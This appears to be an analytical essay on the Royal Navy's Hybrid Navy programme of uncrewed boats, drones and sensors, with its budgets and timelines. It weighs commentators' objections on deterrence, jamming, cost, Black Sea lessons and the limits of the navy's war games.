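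Officials also have to decide the legal status of uncrewed warships. In September the ministry was still working with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to classify and regulate them, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026). For instance, ordinary rules for avoiding collisions require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, and someone has to decide what counts as one when nobody is aboard.

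#### The jet

Jenkins now has a specific aircraft for the carrier demonstration, Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue. In November 2026 he announced an agreement to work towards flying it in British waters in 2027, "including a launch from the carrier". Trevithick noted that the company had announced the aircraft's first flight only the month before, and that operating from a ship may require a new version. The project, called Vanquish, originally aimed to both launch and recover a drone of this class without catapult or arrester gear. In November Jenkins mentioned only the launch, but an air wing must also be able to land its aircraft, which is harder.

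The Nyan launches in October do not meet the target, which calls for a collaborative drone, meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft and return for another mission. Nyan also has a jet engine, but it is a one-way weapon that destroys itself when it strikes. Jenkins worded the target more loosely in April, as "the first jet-powered drone from a carrier", and the Banshees had already met that description in 2021.

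#### The submarine sensors

In April Jenkins promised that Atlantic Bastion would have underwater gliders in the water during 2026, and the year has a few weeks left. The navy now has the contract arrangement it had promised for 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026), a framework agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions, a Hampshire company, will provide the sensors, uncrewed craft and AI for Atlantic Net. A framework sets the terms for later orders, and the ministry said this one would "pave the way" for the £90 million investment.

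Pollard (2026), in *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP's speech at ISPC*, said Atlantic Net would be operational from 2027. Forces News' *Atlantic Net* gives more precise dates of September 2027 for a minimum capability and February 2028 for coverage of three times the area. A few gliders in the water by New Year would therefore meet Jenkins's target without giving the navy a working network. Steve Prest, a retired commodore, told Forces News that few navies contract out submarine detection. The company will run much of the equipment, but the network only detects submarines, and naval and air force crews will hunt them.

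#### The boats

The Beehive boats are the clearest example of delivery. They are Kraken K3 Scouts, small fast boats that can patrol without a crew. The navy ordered 20 for the Royal Marines of 47 Commando and had received them all within months, by April 2026. In November the navy commissioned a 1st Autonomous Squadron to work out how to use craft like these (Chapman, 2026, *HMS Tyne showcases UK's 'Hybrid Navy' ambition in London visit*).

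The navy is also spending £15 million on radars so that some of the boats can watch for hostile drones, according to *Saab receives radar contract from Royal Navy* (Bahtic, 2026). Keeping a radar watch for hours, away from the ships the boat protects, is almost exactly the dull job that Key wanted to hand to machines in 2022.

After acquiring the boats, the navy still had to work out how to operate them from the fleet. It first launched and recovered one from a warship only at the end of 2026, in a proof-of-concept trial described in Forces News' *Royal Navy puts Kraken drone boat through first warship launch and recovery*. The ship was HMS Stirling Castle, the mother ship that had lain idle under Key. Her sailors used an inflatable cradle that protects both vessels in rough water and means nobody has to work at the waterline, one of the more dangerous places to handle a boat.

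#### The money

Chapman reported that the government's 2026 Defence Investment Plan gives the Hybrid Navy £1.5 billion over four years. At the price agreed in 2022, that would buy fewer than two Type 26 frigates. One contract for underwater vehicles accounts for £142 million of it. The £1.5 billion is substantial for boats and sensors but looks small for a family of uncrewed warships, even cheap ones.

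The post of Defence Secretary also changed hands twice in about five months. John Healey resigned in June 2026 after disagreements over the plan, saying the government had failed to commit the resources needed to keep the country safe. Dan Jarvis replaced him and announced the end of the Type 83 that month. By early November Wes Streeting had the job.

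## How did defence commentators receive it, and which objections hold?

Defence commentators seem to have reported Key's speeches more than they debated them. The serious debate about uncrewed warships came after he left and focused on Jenkins's Hybrid Navy. Some of the objections to it also apply to Key's milder version.

### The response to Key

Journalists often wrote about something other than drones. Defense News' *UK Navy chief pushes hypersonic tech* (2022) led its report of the Rosyth speech with hypersonic missiles. After the May 2023 keynote, Allison wrote in the UK Defence Journal that Key had a "compelling vision", but the article was mostly quotation and didn't explain what made the vision compelling. Forces News' *Royal Navy chief* summarised more of the speech without assessing it. The opening of Marine Industry News' *Royal Navy in artificial intelligence push* follows the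 navy's own press release, *Artificial Intelligence, drones and technology focus of First Sea Lord's Keynote Speech* (2023), almost word for word. This coverage shows that the navy got its message out, but it gives little evidence of whether experts agreed.

Readers who commented under Allison's article were less polite. One dismissed the speech as "PR hot air", and another pointed out that neither small uncrewed helicopters nor Banshees need a huge carrier. Several suspected the Treasury would use drones as a reason to buy fewer F-35s. Anonymous comments are poor evidence of expert opinion, but these readers had raised what became one of the main arguments of 2026.

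The mild response is understandable because Key was mostly proposing to add drones to ships the navy already had or had ordered, so nobody had to give anything up. The exception was his remark about an entirely uncrewed air wing, which prompted Wall to write that the use of crewed aircraft on British carriers might be coming to an end.

### Blagden and Prest

Jenkins's policy did involve giving up the Type 83 destroyer. FPRI's *The Hybrid Navy and the United Kingdom's Defence Investment Plan* (2026) describes the large uncrewed vessels meant to help replace it. The Type 91 would carry missiles, the Type 92 would listen for submarines, the Type 93 would be a very large uncrewed submarine and the Type 94 would carry radar. The Common Combat Vessels would direct them over a data network called the Maritime Fighting Web.

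David Blagden, who teaches international security at the University of Exeter, made the most thorough case for caution in April 2026, in evidence published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the High North* (2026). Steve Prest argued for the policy in a series of articles. He became the navy's first Fleet Robotics Officer in 2014 and helped create Unmanned Warrior, a large demonstration of naval robots, in 2016.

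The commentators disagree less than the headlines suggest. Blagden told MPs that uncrewed craft could "absolutely" provide a network of sensors. He compared them to sonobuoys, the disposable listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea, but said the craft last much longer and the navy can move them. He also welcomed robots that clear mines. In *Carriers beat battleships* (December 2025), Prest called the policy a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass, but supported it because he thought the previous plan was certain to fail. Blagden wanted the navy to proceed in small steps and find out how many craft it loses.

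Prest's title refers to his best positive argument, a comparison with aircraft carriers. Carriers beat battleships in the Second World War because their aircraft could find and attack an enemy far beyond the range of a battleship's sensors and guns. Until recently those aircraft needed someone on board, but now they often don't. The comparison is good, but it supports Key at least as well as Jenkins, because a carrier is a crewed ship that sends smaller craft out to fight, which is what Key described.

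### The Black Sea is a poor guide to the Atlantic

Jenkins has repeatedly cited Ukraine's success against the Russian fleet as evidence for his plan. Jennifer Parker, a naval analyst, replied in the Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed and untested* that Ukraine had practised sea denial, which means making an area too dangerous for the enemy to use. Britain also needs sea control, which means making an area safe enough for its own ships. Ukraine only had to threaten Russian ships often enough to keep them in port, but a navy that wants to control the sea has to stay out there and protect convoys or carriers for weeks.

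The craft are different too. Parker wrote that Ukraine used remotely controlled boats, five to eight metres long and packed with explosives, alongside cruise missiles. Industry concepts for the British vessels are 80 to 100 metres long and displace 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes, which makes them too large to be practical as explosive boats.

Blagden made the geographical point most bluntly, describing a "pretty rubbish Russian fleet trapped in a lake", with nearly all its ports within Ukraine's reach. Russia's Northern Fleet is stronger and can get out into the ocean.

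This objection holds, and many supporters of the policy accept it. Parkin, in *Making a cheaper hybrid RN work*, called direct extrapolation from the Black Sea a "major category error", even though he favours the Hybrid Navy. He is a retired rear admiral who ran the navy's development work from 2021 to 2025, mostly under Key. Jenkins himself has warned against applying the Black Sea's geography to the Atlantic, according to the UK Defence Journal.

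Part of Britain's task is sea denial, as Parker acknowledged, because the navy wants to stop Russian submarines moving freely between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But even that task bears little resemblance to Ukraine's, because Ukraine's boats attack ships that are visible on the surface, while the hard part of dealing with a submarine is finding it.

The lesson from Ukraine that applies best to other seas is to improve equipment quickly, and it is the one Key emphasised. Parkin described a "rule of six" under which Ukraine's suppliers aim to hear from a system's users within six hours, update its software within six days, change its hardware within six weeks and replace it completely within six months. The size of the sea makes little difference to these targets, except that engineers can't easily reach a vessel in mid-ocean to change its hardware.

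### Would Russia hesitate to sink one?

Blagden mainly worried that uncrewed ships deter much less than crewed ones because nobody dies when an enemy destroys them. He pointed out that Iran attacked American drones even before the two countries were at war. He said Russia could respond to a line of uncrewed ships in the Atlantic by hiring merchant vessels to try to ram them.

Earlier in the same session he had explained that even a modest British Army battle group in eastern Europe matters because Russia knows that attacking it would mean going to war with a nuclear power. A robot can't deter Russia in that way, or at least not nearly as well.

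Prest was thinking of a different kind of deterrence. He thought Jenkins was telling Russia to look at what had happened in the Black Sea and imagine the same technology used against its Northern Fleet. On this view, Russia holds back because it expects to lose, whether or not British sailors are in the way. Uncrewed craft can contribute to this kind of deterrence if they work.

The objection is strongest in peacetime, when Russia might want to damage British equipment without starting a war. It is also stronger for uncrewed vessels sailing alone on the surface, which a merchant ship could ram. An underwater glider would be hard to hit, and ramming a surface vessel would be much riskier with a frigate alongside. By the same logic, Britain has more freedom to remove a Russian drone.

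This objection is weaker against Key's version. If Russia shot down a drone flying from a frigate, the frigate and its crew would still be there. The drone might reduce the deterrent slightly if it let the frigate stay further away, but replacing the frigate would reduce it much more.

### Jamming and theft

An uncrewed ship needs either a reliable link to a person or enough autonomy to operate without one. Blagden saw problems with both. An enemy can jam or intercept the link, and if a few command centres control the whole fleet, they become obvious targets. A ship that makes its own decisions is harder to jam, but its owners may be unable to stop it from escalating a confrontation.

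In *Maritime autonomous systems*, Prest broke the problem down by which decisions people make and which the boat makes. An uncrewed boat might follow a route and wait for a remote operator to approve any change. It might do the whole job of a coxswain, the person who steers and is responsible for the boat, and avoid other vessels by itself. In wartime, it might lose its link to the operator, find its own way to a launch point and fire at a target that a person had already chosen. With the most autonomy, it might look for targets and attack them without any human input, which Prest noted is contrary to current government policy.

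These levels of autonomy need different sensors and software, and the navy has to choose between them before it can sensibly specify the ship. The vessel also has to work out its position when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Prest thought all this was possible but harder than building the hulls.

Prest also proposed a good test in RUSI's *Hybrid Navy*, published after the investment plan. One ship would fire a Sea Ceptor air defence missile at a target that only an accompanying Type 45 destroyer is tracking. If a ship can't hit a target using another ship's sensors, there isn't much point in putting the missiles on a Type 91 and the radar on a Type 94. The navy could try this with crewed ships it already owns, and Prest wanted it done by the end of 2026. He called it a basic building block, so how difficult the navy finds it would help show how feasible the hybrid fleet is.

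Blagden expected Russia to steal uncrewed vessels and study anything secret aboard them. The navy could leave out its best equipment, but the vessels would then be less useful. It could also arm them to defend themselves. According to Laird's *The Hybrid Navy Gamble* (2026), Parker argued that an undefended vessel is an easy target, but that adding missiles and electronic defences removes much of the saving.

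I don't think anyone has answered these points yet for large vessels operating far from help. They matter less for a drone flying from a frigate, because the link is usually short, the drone returns after its flight, and the ship keeps its own radar and weapons if the link fails.

### Cheap compared with what?

No one in the debate disputes that leaving out the crew saves money on cabins, galleys and much of the safety equipment. Prest was wary of concluding that the ship must therefore be cheap, because a vessel that spends months at sea without anyone to repair it has to be far more reliable than existing ships. The navy must either pay for that reliability or accept that many vessels won't come back.

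Wang (2026), a retired Danish rear admiral, answered in *The Hybrid Fleet Concept* that he would fit a ship that needs eight diesel generators with sixteen, so that half could fail. Repair teams would travel with the fleet and reach the uncrewed vessels by helicopter or boat to replace electronics. This sounds workable, but the technicians would need berths on a crewed ship and weather that lets them cross.

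Wang also gave a target cost for an uncrewed vessel, which is rare. He wanted it to be about 10 per cent of the cost of an average frigate, and thought the whole idea would fail at 50 per cent because the navy could no longer afford to lose the vessels. The Type 26 frigates ordered in 2022 worked out at £840 million each, so 10 per cent is £84 million. Laird put the plan's spending on the four uncrewed types at £1.3 billion or more over four years. That would buy about 15 vessels at Wang's target price, but only three at half the price of a Type 26, if none of it went on design work.

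Most of the uncertainty lies beyond the ship itself. FPRI judged the vision "broadly right" and accepted that a Type 91 would cost a fraction of a destroyer, but warned that the network and its software would not be cheap. It was particularly worried that ministers might underfund the policy if it were sold as a saving. According to the investment plan itself, 47 of 49 major defence projects were late or over budget.

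Key never claimed that drones save money, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to him. His idea of lean crewing is more open to objection. Wills (2026), in *2026 and All That*, cited the American Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship with a minimal crew that relied heavily on maintenance teams ashore. This arrangement often failed to keep the ships at sea for long periods. The ship was crewed but highly automated, which is very close to what Key meant by lean crewing.

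Blagden's point about flexibility also applies to minehunting, where Key's case was otherwise strongest. A crewed minehunter can patrol, investigate a suspicious merchant ship or help a yacht in trouble. It also gives junior officers experience of command before they take over a destroyer. Keeping people out of minefields is still worth it, but the navy has to find another way to do those jobs and train those officers.

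### An excuse for fewer crewed ships?

Britain had 13 destroyers and 35 frigates in 1990. Parker counted six destroyers and seven frigates in mid-2026, with the frigates soon to fall to five. Wills placed the Hybrid Navy in a long series of defence reviews since 1957 in which governments cut the fleet and promised that better technology would make up for it. He feared another "paper fleet" that would be cheaper in theory but arrive late. An MP made the same complaint in July, saying that the systems due to replace the Type 45 existed "only on PowerPoint", according to Westminster Brief's *High North*.

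Prest replied that Jenkins had no better fleet available. Thirteen frigates were on order, but very few would arrive within three years. The navy also had 300 fewer trained people than a year earlier, enough to crew roughly two frigates. Prest later said in Forces News' *Hybrid navy may be a risk* that the Type 83 would not have arrived until the end of the 2030s, and that the navy had neither the sailors to crew it nor the money to proceed. He still called the new approach "hugely risky".

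Both sides can cite fleet numbers in their favour. On paper, the plan doesn't shrink the crewed fleet, because 13 new frigates and at least six Common Combat Vessels would make at least 19 escorts, more than the navy has now. The present shortage arose because the old frigates wore out before their replacements were ready, not because of drones.

The Type 45s begin to retire in 2035, and if the Common Combat Vessels are late, the navy could lose its air defence destroyers with little to replace them. A Common Combat Vessel may also depend on uncrewed partners for much of its firepower, so counting it as equal to a destroyer is generous. I think the risk of a gap in air defence is the most serious objection to the policy, because the navy couldn't easily close that gap by changing policy later.

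Key was more cautious than Jenkins about what to give up, but some objections apply to him too. Wills criticised the habit of relying on a few advanced ships to do the work of many ordinary ones. That criticism applies fairly well to Key's defence of expensive submarine hunters, but less well to Jenkins, who wants more hulls. Key's wish to retire old equipment early also risks leaving a capability gap.

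Parkin supports the policy but insists that it must stay centred on "high-end crewed platforms". His position is closer to what Key said than to Jenkins's rule of using crews only where necessary.

### What the war games can tell us

Jenkins's best evidence should be his war games. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that he hosted one for senior officers at Southwick Park in Hampshire on 30 September 2025, where people from the other services, universities and industry questioned their decisions. His co-host was the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, part of the military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. The game was a structured discussion of how the navy would cope with a crisis in 2029. It produced qualitative insights and hypotheses for later research, according to Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Anchoring NATO Advantage* (2025).

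Government scientists also studied the concept for three months in late 2025, using workshops, tabletop exercises and some modelling. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has described that work but not its results. By December, the foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's *International Sea Power Conference 2025* (2025) already attributed the policy to "extensive wargaming".

The well-known wargame results came later. In *First Sea Lord speech at RUSI*, Jenkins said the first navy-wide game to test the Hybrid Navy took place at Southwick Park in late March 2026. He reported a substantial increase in combat mass, measured by weapons and sensors, and three times the missile capacity. In May, according to Naval News' *First Sea Lord insists no alternative to Hybrid Navy*, he said the comparison was with "our current fleet" and that the games showed the plan would work.

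Key didn't say in either speech how many ships each fleet had, what they cost, which year the war game was set in or how the enemy behaved. The navy does not appear to have published a report with these details. UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy drone warship fleet could triple missile capacity* sensibly treated the threefold increase as a claim from a war game rather than a demonstrated capability.

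One of that article's readers pointed out a more basic problem: a game's organisers mostly set the missile capacity themselves. If they give one side a dozen extra ships full of missiles, it has more missiles before anyone makes a decision. The game can't show that the navy could afford those ships or keep them working in an Atlantic winter. Jenkins's other claim, that the chances of mission success rose notably, is more interesting because it depends on what happened during play, but he gave no figures for it.

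The current fleet is also easy to outperform, since almost everyone agrees that it is too small. Blagden offered MPs a better comparison, between 30 uncrewed sloops and 10 small warships with crews of 20 or 30, each able to tow a sonar and launch a drone armed with a torpedo. A game that gave both fleets the same budget and allowed the enemy to use ramming and jamming would be much harder for the Hybrid Navy to win, but a win would be much more convincing.
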